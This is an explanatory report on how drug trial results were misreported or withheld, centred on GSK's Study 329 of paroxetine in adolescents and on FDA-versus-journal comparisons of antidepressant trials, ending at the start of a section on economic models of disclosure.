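Between April 1994 and March 1997, psychiatrists at ten American and two Canadian centres enrolled 275 people aged 12 to 18 who had had major depression for at least eight weeks. They excluded anyone who had a definite suicide plan or had attempted suicide during the current episode. They randomly assigned 93 patients to paroxetine, 95 to the older antidepressant imipramine and 87 to placebo. Treatment lasted eight weeks, and patients who improved could continue for another six months.

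Both primary outcomes came from the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, on which a higher score means worse depression. One was the average fall in score over the eight weeks. The other was the proportion of patients who "responded", meaning their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. Under the protocol, a difference of 4 points between drug and placebo counted as large enough to matter to patients. Secondary outcomes included other ratings of depression, measures of self-esteem and daily functioning, and relapses.

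The top two rows of this table give the results on the planned primary outcomes from *Restoring Study 329*, a later reanalysis by Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015). The bottom row gives a result from the original article.

| Result at eight weeks | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in Hamilton score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.20 |
| Score fell by half or ended at 8 or below | 60 of 90 (67%) | 55 of 94 (59%) | 48 of 87 (55%) | 0.27 |
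| Score ended at 8 or below | 57 of 90 (63%) | 47 of 94 (50%) | 40 of 87 (46%) | 0.02 |

The p-values in the top two rows come from tests of all three groups at once, as the protocol required. The last p-value is for paroxetine against placebo alone. On the main scale, patients on paroxetine improved by 1.6 points more than those on placebo, less than half the difference the sponsor had said would matter. A trial of this size could have missed a small benefit, but its results gave no grounds for calling the drug effective.

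### How the article reached "effective"

In July 2001 the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* published *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression*, by Keller, Ryan and colleagues. They concluded in the abstract that paroxetine "is generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents". Brown University, which employed the first author, Martin Keller, announced the findings in *Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds* (2001). In the announcement, Keller called them the first substantial evidence of a safe and effective antidepressant for this age group.

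According to the article, paroxetine beat placebo on four measures, including "response (i.e., primary outcome measure)". The percentages that followed counted only patients whose score ended at 8 or below, but the definition in the article's methods section also included patients whose score had fallen by half. Subtracting one row of the table from the other shows that the narrower definition removed three responders from the paroxetine group and eight from the placebo group, widening the gap between the groups from about 11 percentage points to about 17. A simple comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.12 on the planned definition, against the 0.02 that the article reported.

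The other three favourable measures were one question about depressed mood from the Hamilton scale, a similar item from a different interview, and the share of patients whom doctors rated much or very much improved. Keller and colleagues wrote that they had declared these measures in advance. Le Noury and colleagues found none of the four favourable measures among the outcomes in the protocol or its amendments. The company's study report attributed them to an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury's team repeatedly asked GSK for the plan but never received it.

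In *Study 329*, a reply to the original authors, Jureidini, Healy and colleagues (2016) count 19 outcomes added to the original eight, some of them after the treatment groups were known. This gave the trial's staff 27 outcomes to choose from. If the drug did nothing, one or two of these would on average be significant by chance. The four significant differences could still be due to chance because the measures overlap heavily, so a group of teenagers who happened to be in better spirits when assessed would do better on all of them. Jureidini and colleagues add that the four differences were significant in week eight but in none of the seven earlier weekly assessments.

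When lawyers questioned the authors under oath, they described the results much more cautiously than they had in the abstract. James McCafferty, a GSK employee listed as an author, said that the trial had shown a "sign" of efficacy that later studies needed to confirm. Neal Ryan, the second author, called it a "signal" and agreed that the trial had not conclusively proved that Paxil worked. Michael Strober called the results "suggestive". The article would have been far easier to defend if the abstract had used any of these words.

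### Suicidal events under "emotional lability"

SmithKline Beecham's staff translated the doctors' descriptions of side effects into standard terms from the company's coding dictionary. They coded most suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability" (the "mood lability" that Zarin and Tse mention). Most doctors take the phrase to mean mood swings, which are unsurprising in a depressed 15-year-old.

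Keller and colleagues then placed emotional lability under the heading "nervous system", alongside headaches and dizziness. They reported 115 events under that heading on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of less than two to one in groups of similar size. But headaches and dizziness, which are common and mostly harmless, accounted for 54 of the events on paroxetine and 50 of those on placebo, and including them made the difference in psychiatric events look smaller. Without them, the comparison is 61 to 15, or about four to one.

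The article's table also left out any kind of event that affected fewer than 5% of patients. This is a common way to save space, but it can hide side effects that are rare but serious. The article called paroxetine "generally well tolerated". That was generous, because the company's study report had recorded serious adverse events, which included suicidal gestures and hospital admissions, in 11 patients on paroxetine, five on imipramine and two on placebo.

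### The 1998 document and two other trials

By the autumn of 1998 the company had results from Study 329 and from Study 377, a second trial in adolescents, mostly outside North America. Paroxetine had failed in both. An internal company document from that October set the aim of managing the data "to minimize any potential negative commercial impact". It said that admitting the lack of efficacy would be "commercially unacceptable" because it would undermine paroxetine's profile. The plan was to publish the favourable parts of Study 329. CMAJ (2004) reported on the document after it became public early that year.

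Merck's memos on Vioxx recorded what the company knew about the drug's risks. SmithKline Beecham's document, written nearly three years before the article appeared, also gives a commercial reason for keeping quiet. It does not show that the academic authors shared this aim or had seen the document. In February 2004, after reading it, Keller emailed GSK to ask why the authors had judged the study positive in 2001 if the company had judged it negative in 1998. On its face, the email suggests that he had not known the company's view.

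A third trial, Study 701, also failed. According to *Paroxetine treatment in children and adolescents with major depressive disorder* (2006), 206 patients aged 7 to 17 received paroxetine or placebo in 2000 and 2001. Murgatroyd alleges that GSK knew the outcome about six months before the Keller article came out. Journals did not publish the other two failed trials, Studies 377 and 701, until 2006. For five years, a doctor searching the journals for the company's trials of Paxil in depressed adolescents would have found only Study 329, an apparent success.

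In 2002 GSK submitted all three trials to the FDA and described them as negative, according to *You Say Retractable, We Say Intractable* (Healy, 2026). David Healy is a psychiatrist who has testified for patients suing GSK. Companies had good reason to submit even failed trials, because under a 1997 law they could gain six more months of protection from competitors by testing a drug in children. Graham Emslie, a co-author of the Keller article, told Psychiatric News in 2004 that most of the data on these drugs in children existed because of that law, not because the companies wanted to do the studies. In October 2002 the FDA's Russell Katz wrote to GSK agreeing that all three trials had failed to show efficacy. Healy says the agency also agreed to GSK's request not to mention this on the drug's label.

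GSK gave its sales staff a different message. In August 2001 the Paxil marketing team sent the Keller article to some 2,000 sales representatives with a memo calling the drug "truly a REMARKABLE product". American doctors may prescribe a drug for a use the FDA has not approved (off-label prescribing), but the company may not promote that use. The Justice Department later found the representatives' notes of their visits, including one about discussing the adolescent study with a doctor at a Houston Astros baseball game.

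Other researchers repeated the claim. Jureidini and McHenry, in work that Murgatroyd cites, found 153 articles by 2008 that referred to the trial's efficacy results. Of these, 68 contained false claims that paroxetine had worked, and another 54 could have left readers thinking it had.

### The reanalysis from patient records

In 2013 a group of researchers that included Peter Doshi, now a senior editor at *The BMJ*, started an initiative called Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT). They asked sponsors to publish their unpublished trials and correct the misreported ones. If a sponsor declined, outsiders would write up the trial from whatever documents they could get. *Study 329*, an editorial in *The BMJ* (Godlee, 2015), describes this as a way for researchers with no connection to a trial to publish it.

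GSK did not offer to correct Study 329, but it helped researchers who wanted to. It approved the analysis plan of Le Noury and colleagues in December 2013 and gave them access to the patients' case report forms, which ran to about 77,000 pages. The researchers could read the forms only through a remote computer system so slow that, in effect, one person had to do the work. They examined the forms of 93 patients, about a third of the total, choosing those who had left the trial early and eight others already known to have become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing.

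The reanalysis closely matched the company's unpublished study report on efficacy, and nobody had invented or altered the depression scores. The researchers kept to the outcomes in the protocol, and on those neither paroxetine nor imipramine did significantly better than placebo.

To count the harms again, they went back to what the trial's doctors had originally written. They coded these descriptions with MedDRA, the dictionary that drug regulators and GSK itself now use. Its terms stay closer to the original wording, and it has separate ones for suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. They coded without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They also counted events that happened as patients came off the tablets at the end of the eight weeks. The company had assigned these events to the later phase of the trial.

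| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Le Noury and colleagues, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The company's listings also left out some adverse events recorded in the case report forms. For the 31 paroxetine patients whose forms the researchers read, the forms had 159 events and the listings had 136. More than half of the missing events were psychiatric. The listings also omitted events in the other two groups, so this looks more like careless transcription than an effort to make paroxetine look safer.

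Such checks are rare. Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015) cites a review that found only 37 published reanalyses of clinical trials, five of them by people independent of the original report. About a third of the 37 led to a different interpretation.

### The original authors' objections

GSK told the reanalysis team that the 2001 article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors", and that it did not agree that the article was false, fraudulent or misleading. Nine of the article's authors, including Keller and Ryan, sent journalists a longer defence, which Healy (2015) reprints in *Study 329*.

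The authors said that they, not the sponsor, had added the extra outcomes, and had done so before learning who had taken which drug. Child psychiatrists had come to think that the Hamilton scale measured mood poorly in young people, which is a respectable scientific reason for changing an outcome. But Jureidini and colleagues point out that two of the four added measures came from the Hamilton scale, while none of the planned secondary outcomes that the authors had dropped did. The authors could settle the question of timing by producing the dated analysis plan, but by 2016 neither they nor GSK had done so. The argument also does not explain why the article described a narrower measure as the primary outcome.

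On harms, the authors said that MedDRA did not exist when they ran the trial and that it was unfair to judge them by it. They have a point about the dictionary. *Coding of adverse events of suicidality in clinical study reports* examined nine trials, six of which used COSTART, the older FDA dictionary from which SmithKline Beecham developed its own. Vague terms obscured suicidal thoughts in some of those trials' tables too, so SmithKline Beecham may not have chosen "emotional lability" with this trial in mind. Still, the authors could have added a sentence in plain English saying that several of these patients had been suicidal.

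They also objected that the reanalysis applied strict statistical tests to benefits and none to harms. Le Noury and colleagues had reasoned that no one designs a trial to be large enough to test for rare harms, so a non-significant result would be falsely reassuring. The objection still has some force, because readers need to know whether chance could explain the numbers. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the article's 5 against 1 and about 0.02 for the reanalysis's 11 against 2. The recount therefore makes a real difference, though it depends partly on judgement. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers could reasonably classify some cases differently, name three that are open to dispute, and have put their data online so that anyone can try classifying the cases themselves.

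The critics also have competing interests. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that Healy had been an expert witness against GSK and that a law firm suing the company over Study 329 had paid Jureidini. In their formal response in *The BMJ*, the original authors alleged bias. The reanalysis team answered that the best protection against bias was to follow the original protocol and publish the data. That answer is convincing on efficacy, because the company's own figures give the same result.

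Who wrote the article is also in dispute. Sally Laden, who worked for a medical publishing firm hired by the company, wrote the first draft. Critics call this ghostwriting, and *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* says Laden produced every draft from a summary of the study report, with limited input from the named authors. The published article thanks Laden for "editorial assistance". The nine authors replied that academics had initiated the study and mainly written the report, and that the process was not ghostwriting. The article states that each author had access to the data. According to Murgatroyd, Ryan testified that none of the psychiatrists had seen the raw data.

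Later research has not shown that paroxetine works in this age group, though it may have a small benefit. *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents*, a review of reviews, cites a pooled analysis of trials in 5,260 young people. The estimated effect of paroxetine was −0.16 standard deviations (negative numbers favour the drug), with an interval from −0.86 to 0.54. The estimate for fluoxetine (Prozac) was −0.51, with an interval that excluded zero.

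### Warnings, lawsuits and settlements

The British medicines regulator warned in 2003 that doctors should not use Seroxat for depression in anyone under 18. On 19 June that year the FDA recommended against Paxil for the same group and said there was no evidence it worked. The European agency cited an increased risk of suicidal behaviour and hostility. Andrew Mosholder of the FDA estimated that paroxetine might be causing about 8,500 extra suicide attempts a year among American adolescents, a rough projection from a small number of events. Health Canada issued a warning about seven antidepressants in February 2004. Later that year the FDA required antidepressant labels to carry a black-box warning, its most prominent type, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in the young.

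In May 2004 GSK wrote to American doctors that trials of Paxil had "failed to demonstrate efficacy in pediatric depression", but the journal article reporting that the drug was effective in adolescents remained unchanged.

In 2004 the New York attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud, alleging that the company had suppressed and misreported its trials of paroxetine in children. GSK settled and agreed to post its trial results online, which created a public record covering many of its drugs several years before federal law required something similar of the whole industry. With these results, Sugarman, Loree and colleagues could analyse a complete set of the company's paroxetine trials, published and unpublished, for their study of adults, *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (2014).

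The British regulator spent more than four years investigating whether GSK had committed a crime by failing to hand over its safety data sooner. The inquiry ended in 2008 without a prosecution. Government lawyers had concluded that the law at the time did not clearly require a company to report safety findings from trials of unlicensed uses, such as giving Paxil to children with depression.

The American case ended in 2012, when GSK pleaded guilty to criminal charges, including unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents, and agreed to pay $3 billion. The government also alleged that the company had helped to prepare, publish and distribute a misleading journal article, which the Justice Department said "distorted the study results" (quoted in Murgatroyd). Only part of the $3 billion relates to Study 329, because the settlement also covered other drugs and conduct.

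### Twenty-four years to a first notice

According to Murgatroyd, the journal's peer reviewers questioned the claims of efficacy before publication. Healy says that another journal, *JAMA*, had already rejected the manuscript. Ryan testified in 2006 that the article needed an addendum after further suicidal events had come to light in the paroxetine group. No addendum appeared, and the journal added no notice after the FDA's statement, GSK's letter to doctors, the guilty plea or the reanalysis. One defender of the article, quoted in The Brown Daily Herald's *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015), wrote that judging whether conclusions match the data is part of peer review and that this paper had passed it. But the peer reviewers had neither the patient records nor the 1998 document, and they could not have considered evidence that came out later.

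Murgatroyd, by then retired, sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, in August 2025 and filed an amended complaint on 8 September. He argued that they were selling consumers a deceptive product by charging up to $41.50 for a copy of the paper. He asked for a retraction and a corrective notice, but not damages. On 30 September the journal published an expression of concern, a notice that an article is under question, for the first time in the 24 years since the paper's publication.

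The notice mentions "concerns that have been raised about the article" without saying what they are. In Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, Doshi called it "devoid of detail" and asked who was conducting the review and whether the findings would be public. The journal's owner described the notice as an interim measure and would not discuss its timing. Murgatroyd and Jureidini credit the lawsuit with prompting the notice. The sequence of dates supports this but cannot prove it.

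A judge dismissed the case on 24 March 2026 without deciding whether the article was misleading. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) found that Murgatroyd lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim. He had bought the article for a book he was writing, not to test it on behalf of the public. The judge also held that an article about Paxil is not a consumer good, although Paxil itself is. Murgatroyd can sue again, and by July he was preparing to do so, according to Healy. The journal's review was still open in April, when Retraction Watch published *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026), and Healy reported no outcome in July.

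GSK now describes the trial more candidly than the article does. Healy quotes a summary on the company's French website in July 2026 and complains that it still presents paroxetine as beneficial. It does, but it also states that the benefit on the primary outcomes "did not achieve statistical significance", and it lists remission, which Keller and colleagues had presented as the primary outcome, among the secondary ones.

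An editor could have corrected the Study 329 article in 2001 without retracting it or accusing anyone of fraud. The article called an outcome primary when it was not, and anyone could confirm the error by comparing two of its pages. A journal can have fair reasons not to retract an article. Editors usually reserve retraction for fabricated data or findings that nobody can rely on, and the depression scores in Study 329 were real. The researchers also still stand by their work, and an editor who overrules them may face a lawsuit.

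The journal had little to gain from a correction, which would have embarrassed its authors, reviewers and editor, and no outside body could demand one. *The New England Journal of Medicine* took five years to print a notice about the missing heart attacks in VIGOR, and it too acted only with litigation under way. Two notorious cases cannot establish how journals usually behave, but in both the correction depended on outsiders who had obtained the company's files. Most trials never attract that kind of attention. By October 2025 other papers had cited the Keller article 451 times.

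## Comparing regulators' files with the medical journals

For the drugs it approves, the FDA has a list of trials made before the results were known, so researchers can use it to measure how often companies withhold unfavourable results. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support an application, report the results using the methods in each protocol and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. This leaves less room to manipulate the analysis, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a 2008 commentary.

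Researchers can search the journals for each trial in the FDA's file to find which trials are missing from the literature. If an article's main result differs from the one in the file, its authors have probably changed the outcome or the analysis.

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" in 1979 (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). He described a worst case in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% stay in researchers' drawers. Nearly 30 years later, Rosenthal co-authored a study that measured how far the antidepressant literature had moved towards this worst case.

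### Seventy-four trials of older antidepressants

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) drew on the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants that the agency had approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 adult patients. Erick Turner, the lead author, had once reviewed drugs for the FDA. For each trial, the team recorded whether the FDA had judged the result on the primary outcome positive or negative. They called a trial "questionable" if it had missed its primary outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones, or if the FDA regarded it as a failed test that could not show whether the drug worked.

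The team then searched for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer by telephone or email, and finally by certified letter with a deadline. Few of the articles named a primary outcome, so the team used whichever comparison of drug and placebo was reported first.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
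|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 were unfavourable. Leaving out these 23 trials would alone have raised the positive share to 37 of 51, or 73%. The rest of the increase came from 11 trials that authors presented as positive although the FDA had not judged them so.

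Those 11 make up most of the 14 unfavourable trials that reached a journal. Nine of the 11 articles left out the result on the planned primary outcome. The other two reported it but gave more prominence to a favourable finding. Outcome switching like that in Study 329 was therefore the usual way to publish an unsuccessful antidepressant trial in this period.

The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with medians of 146 and 153 patients respectively. The count of 23 unpublished trials is probably a little too high, because Turner and colleagues ignored articles that covered several trials at once, and some of the "unpublished" results had appeared in those.

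### How much the drugs' benefits grew in print

A percentage of positive trials is a crude measure, so the team also calculated an effect size for each trial. They used Hedges's g, which is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Many reports omitted the averages, so the team worked backwards from the p-value to a test statistic, t, and then used this formula:

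g = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients on the drug and on placebo. In the FDA's data the average effect was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.35). In the journals it was 0.41 (0.36 to 0.45), about a third higher. If patients' scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means the average patient on the drug did better than about 62% of those on placebo. At 0.41 the figure is about 66%. In the journals, a fairly small benefit looked somewhat larger and far more dependable than it was.

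The formula also helps explain why so many trials of working drugs failed. With 75 patients in each group, a trial reaches statistical significance only if it measures an effect size of about 0.32 or more. If the true effect size is 0.31, roughly half of such trials will miss that threshold by chance. This is close to what the FDA found when it judged 51% of the trials positive. Each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled all its trials. The companies could have published the failed trials with this explanation.

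The distortion varied widely between drugs. The apparent effect was 69% larger in the journals for nefazodone and 64% larger for sertraline (Zoloft), but only 11% larger for controlled-release paroxetine. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses the same data, the share of trials left unpublished ranged from zero for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 60% for sertraline and 67% for bupropion. Fluoxetine's effect was still 14% larger in the journals, so publishing every trial doesn't guarantee an accurate picture.

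### What improved with newer antidepressants

Fourteen years later, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. The agency's files contained 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA again judged half of them positive, and all 15 of those appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as unsuccessful, six remained unpublished, and two appeared only in an article that combined them and presented an apparent success. The 2008 study had ignored such combined articles. By its method, the journals contained 22 trials, of which 15 (68%) were positive, compared with 50% in the FDA's files. The gap between the journals and the files was about 18 percentage points for the newer drugs, down from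 43 for the older ones.

The share of unfavourable trials that companies reported openly rose from 11% to 47%. The 2022 article counts 4 of 37 older trials as openly reported and the 2008 article counts 3 of 36, but this hardly affects the comparison. After adjusting for each trial's result, the odds of open reporting were 6.6 times higher for the newer drugs. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few trials (the confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 26.4).

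The average also hides large differences between the four drugs.

| Drug and year of approval | Trials | Positive to the FDA | Not positive | Not positive and openly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desvenlafaxine, 2008 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Vilazodone, 2011 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Levomilnacipran, 2013 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Vortioxetine, 2013 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Journals published two trials of vilazodone, with 877 patients, and both were successful. The FDA had five more, with about 2,050 patients, and had judged all five negative. For the two drugs approved in 2013, journals published every trial, with conclusions that matched the FDA's. A single company usually decides how to report all the trials of its drug, so the 47% is better seen as the result of a handful of decisions than of 15 independent ones.

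The article that presented two failed desvenlafaxine trials as a success shows how a paper can mislead readers without leaving out any results. It pooled the two trials and, instead of carrying forward each dropout's last recorded score as planned, used a statistical model to account for dropouts. The pooled result became significant. Turner and colleagues pooled the trials by the planned method and found an effect of only 0.10, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.27). The article did report the separate, non-significant results, but they began on the fifth page of the results section and the abstract did not mention them.

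For the four drugs together, the average effect was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. This inflation of 0.05 was half that for the older drugs. When the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the inflation disappeared, and the average was 0.33 in both sources. These are the doses patients take, but the FDA chooses which doses to approve largely by seeing which ones succeeded, so this analysis excludes many of the failures before the comparison starts.

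Trial registration became compulsory between the approvals of the two groups of drugs, but antidepressants also drew lawsuits and bad publicity in that period, and the comparison cannot separate these effects. It also cannot be used to estimate the rate of reporting bias in medicine as a whole. Turner's group has found the same bias, but less of it, in trials of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety. Antidepressants have modest effects and fail many trials, so their makers have more unfavourable results to withhold.

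### Reboxetine and Tamiflu

In Turner's two studies, leaving out unfavourable results made drugs that worked look more effective than they were. With reboxetine, an antidepressant that European doctors had been prescribing for over a decade by 2010, the missing results cast doubt on whether the drug worked at all. Eyding and colleagues (2010), from the German institute IQWiG, combined the published trials with data that Pfizer had at first withheld, which covered most of the patients. In the published data alone, reboxetine seemed better than placebo and roughly as good as the most common type of antidepressant. In the full data, it had no clear advantage over placebo, did worse than the other antidepressants, and caused more side effects than the journals had suggested.

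For the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu), even a list of trials and their main results would not have been enough. Governments had stockpiled the drug for a pandemic, partly because they believed it prevented pneumonia and kept people out of hospital. Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, had accepted in an earlier review that the drug reduced complications. That review relied on a company-funded analysis that pooled ten trials, most of them unpublished. After a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, questioned this, the reviewers asked the manufacturer, Roche, for the underlying data and spent years trying to get it.

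The Cochrane team reviewing oseltamivir wanted the clinical study reports, the very long documents that companies prepare for regulators. These contain the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed tables of results and harms, most of which don't fit in a journal article. The team used them to check how the trials had defined complications such as pneumonia, and found that many of the diagnoses had not been firmly confirmed. Their 2014 review concluded that oseltamivir shortened flu symptoms in adults by less than a day and caused nausea and vomiting. They found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions or serious complications.

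Not everyone accepts that conclusion. Dobson and colleagues (2015), funded through a foundation with a grant from Roche, analysed patient-level data and found fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed influenza who took the drug. Part of the disagreement is about which patients to count, because doctors often prescribe the drug before knowing whether a patient has influenza. If Roche had released the reports sooner, outsiders could have debated this before governments bought their stockpiles.

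### Was it enough that the regulator knew?

Drug companies have a serious reply to these findings, which is that they hid nothing from the regulators who decided on approval. The FDA saw all 74 of the older antidepressant trials, including the failures, and still approved the drugs. It checked the raw data rather than relying on journals. A doctor can therefore infer that experts with full information thought the benefits of any drug on the market outweighed its risks.

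This is a good answer to the charge that the companies tricked the FDA into approving useless antidepressants. But approval settles only whether a drug works well enough to sell. A doctor with a depressed patient needs to know how well it works and which of a dozen drugs to try first, and selective publication distorts those comparisons. Venlafaxine had a larger effect than mirtazapine in the FDA's data (0.40 against 0.35), but a smaller one in the journals (0.51 against 0.57). The order of sertraline and escitalopram was also reversed. Doctors could see only the journals' ranking. Neither ranking is reliable, though, because the differences are small and the trials did not compare the drugs directly.

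A regulator's knowledge is also of little use to doctors who can't access it. Turner's team found the reviews of four drugs on the FDA's website, but for the other eight they needed paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Few doctors would seek out such copies before writing a prescription. The regulator's view of oseltamivir was public, since the American label stated that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. Governments and medical bodies still relied on the more favourable published analysis.

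The public sometimes learns the regulator's opinion only from the company. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the sponsor a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. The agency treated these letters as confidential for many years but has since decided to publish them. Lurie and colleagues (2015), who worked at the FDA and could read the letters, compared them with the press releases that companies issued about the same decisions. Most of the FDA's stated concerns about safety and efficacy did not appear in the press releases, and some companies issued no release at all. In several letters the FDA reported more deaths among patients on the drug, which the companies almost always left out.

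A press release is a short document for investors, so it can reasonably leave out some of the criticisms in a long technical letter, such as a query about a factory. Omitting extra deaths is much harder to defend. Patients could not buy the rejected drugs, but some had already taken them in trials, and others might join the next trial after reading an incomplete account of the last.

### Did the journals cause the bias?

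Companies can blame the journals, since editors prefer positive findings and a company cannot force them to publish an unfavourable result. Turner and colleagues say they could not tell whether sponsors had failed to submit the unpublished trials or editors had rejected them.

Other evidence suggests that journal editors were a minor cause of non-publication. The surveys that Song and colleagues gathered support this but contain little evidence about large companies. Comparing two antidepressants, vortioxetine and vilazodone, tests it more directly. Journals published all four of vortioxetine's unsuccessful trials between 2012 and 2015. None of vilazodone's five unsuccessful trials appeared, though several were of similar size. Editors were evidently willing to publish failed antidepressant trials by then, at least when a company submitted them.

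Editors share the blame for outcome switching, because they could have asked for the protocol and compared its primary outcome with the one in the manuscript. But the authors decided what to include in the nine articles that omitted the planned primary outcome. They may have thought that a journal would otherwise reject the paper, which would explain their choice but not make the articles more accurate.

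### The FDA's verdict and the ASCEND trial

All these comparisons treat the FDA's reading of a trial as correct, but that reading is also a judgement. The 12 "questionable" trials in the 2008 study are the most open to disagreement. An academic might think that success on several secondary outcomes deserves a favourable article, and six of the 12 got one. Even without these 12, the FDA would have judged 61% of the trials positive, while 93% of those published in journals would still have appeared positive.

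Turner and colleagues argue that somebody has to choose the outcomes before seeing the data. They do not argue that the outcomes agreed with the FDA are always the best ones.

Such disagreements still arise, as with the antidepressant Auvelity. It combines dextromethorphan, a cough-medicine ingredient, with the older antidepressant bupropion, which slows the body's breakdown of dextromethorphan. Its manufacturer, Axsome, compared it with bupropion alone in a trial called ASCEND. The *American Journal of Psychiatry* published the results in 2022, with Axsome's chief executive, Herriot Tabuteau, as first author. Depression scores fell by 13.7 points on Auvelity and 8.8 on bupropion (p < 0.001), according to Psychiatric Times' *Positive Results for Dextromethorphan-Bupropion ASCEND Phase 2 Clinical Trial*. Tabuteau called ASCEND one of the pivotal trials behind the company's application.

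In November 2026 the physician Kevin Kennedy wrote in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that the agency had judged the trial, ASCEND, negative and that its analysis differed in major ways from the published article. Kennedy had spent more than 200 hours on FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings, and made the case in a letter to the same journal.

The evidence in other documents is more mixed. The FDA's *Other Review(s)* (2022), a set of internal memos on Auvelity, records that the agency gave the drug "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development, in March 2019 because of positive topline results from ASCEND. Topline results are a company's first headline figures, so the status does not show that the FDA's statisticians later agreed with them. In August 2021 the agency's psychiatry division was planning to send Axsome a rejection letter because of "outstanding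 clinical deficiencies", which the memo does not specify. The agency later extended its review and approved the drug in 2022.

The outcome the company chose in advance matters because a drug can succeed on one measure and fail on another. *Auvelity*, an article about the drug in a psychiatric journal, gives ASCEND's primary outcome as the average change in depression score across weeks one to six. Auvelity's larger trial, GEMINI, used the change at week six, according to CenterWatch's *Auvelity (dextromethorphan HBr-bupropion HCl) extended-release tablet*. Averaging over the six weeks favours a drug that works quickly, while a week-six measure shows only how patients are doing at the end. Either is a sensible choice if the researchers make it beforehand.

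Psychiatric News' *FDA Approves Rapid-Acting Oral Antidepressant* reports that the trial had 97 adults, but *Auvelity* reports 80. If 97 people entered the trial and only 80 were analysed, the analysis left out more than one in six. Researchers can have good reasons for excluding patients, such as a wrong diagnosis, but an intention-to-treat analysis would have included them all.

Auvelity could still be useful even if Kennedy is right about ASCEND. In GEMINI, a trial of 327 adults, scores fell by 16 points on the drug and 12 on placebo. CenterWatch describes GEMINI as the main support for approval and ASCEND as "confirmatory evidence". A regulator can find a trial helpful as background even when it missed its primary outcome, much as with the "questionable" trials of the 1990s. But a journal article that presented such a trial as a clear success would still mislead its readers.

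### Trials that never reach the regulator

Both of Turner's studies left out trials that sponsors ran after approval, often to promote the drug or compare it with a rival. The researchers also looked only at trials in depression, so they would not have counted a trial that tested the same drug for another condition and found no benefit. The 74 trials included only adults, so Study 329 is not among them.

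Both studies also measured benefits but not harms, a large gap given that the Vioxx case was about heart attacks and the most serious part of Study 329 was about suicide. Turner and colleagues mention their earlier finding that articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious adverse events incompletely or in conflict with the FDA's information. Harms are harder to compare than efficacy, because a trial has one or two primary outcomes but may record hundreds of kinds of adverse event, and the FDA does not give a single verdict on them.

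Drugs that fail completely are the hardest to study in this way. If a company gives up on a drug after disappointing trials, it never applies for approval, and the FDA publishes no review to compare with the journals. No doctor will prescribe the drug, but another company may test a similar compound on new volunteers without knowing what happened to the first ones.

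## Economic models of voluntary and compulsory disclosure

Of the 23 older antidepressant trials that Turner's team could not find in the journals, 22 were unfavourable. Anyone who knew that a company had finished a trial but not published it could have guessed that the result was unfavourable. Economists have studied this kind of guess since about 1980, using models in which a seller knows something about a product that the buyer does not. For drugs, the seller is the sponsor, and the buyer represents the doctors, patients and insurers who decide whether to use the drug. The models help explain why sponsors benefit from hiding results and how a trial register can reduce that benefit. Some economists also use them to argue that compulsory disclosure could leave doctors knowing less than before.

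### Why silence should give a company away

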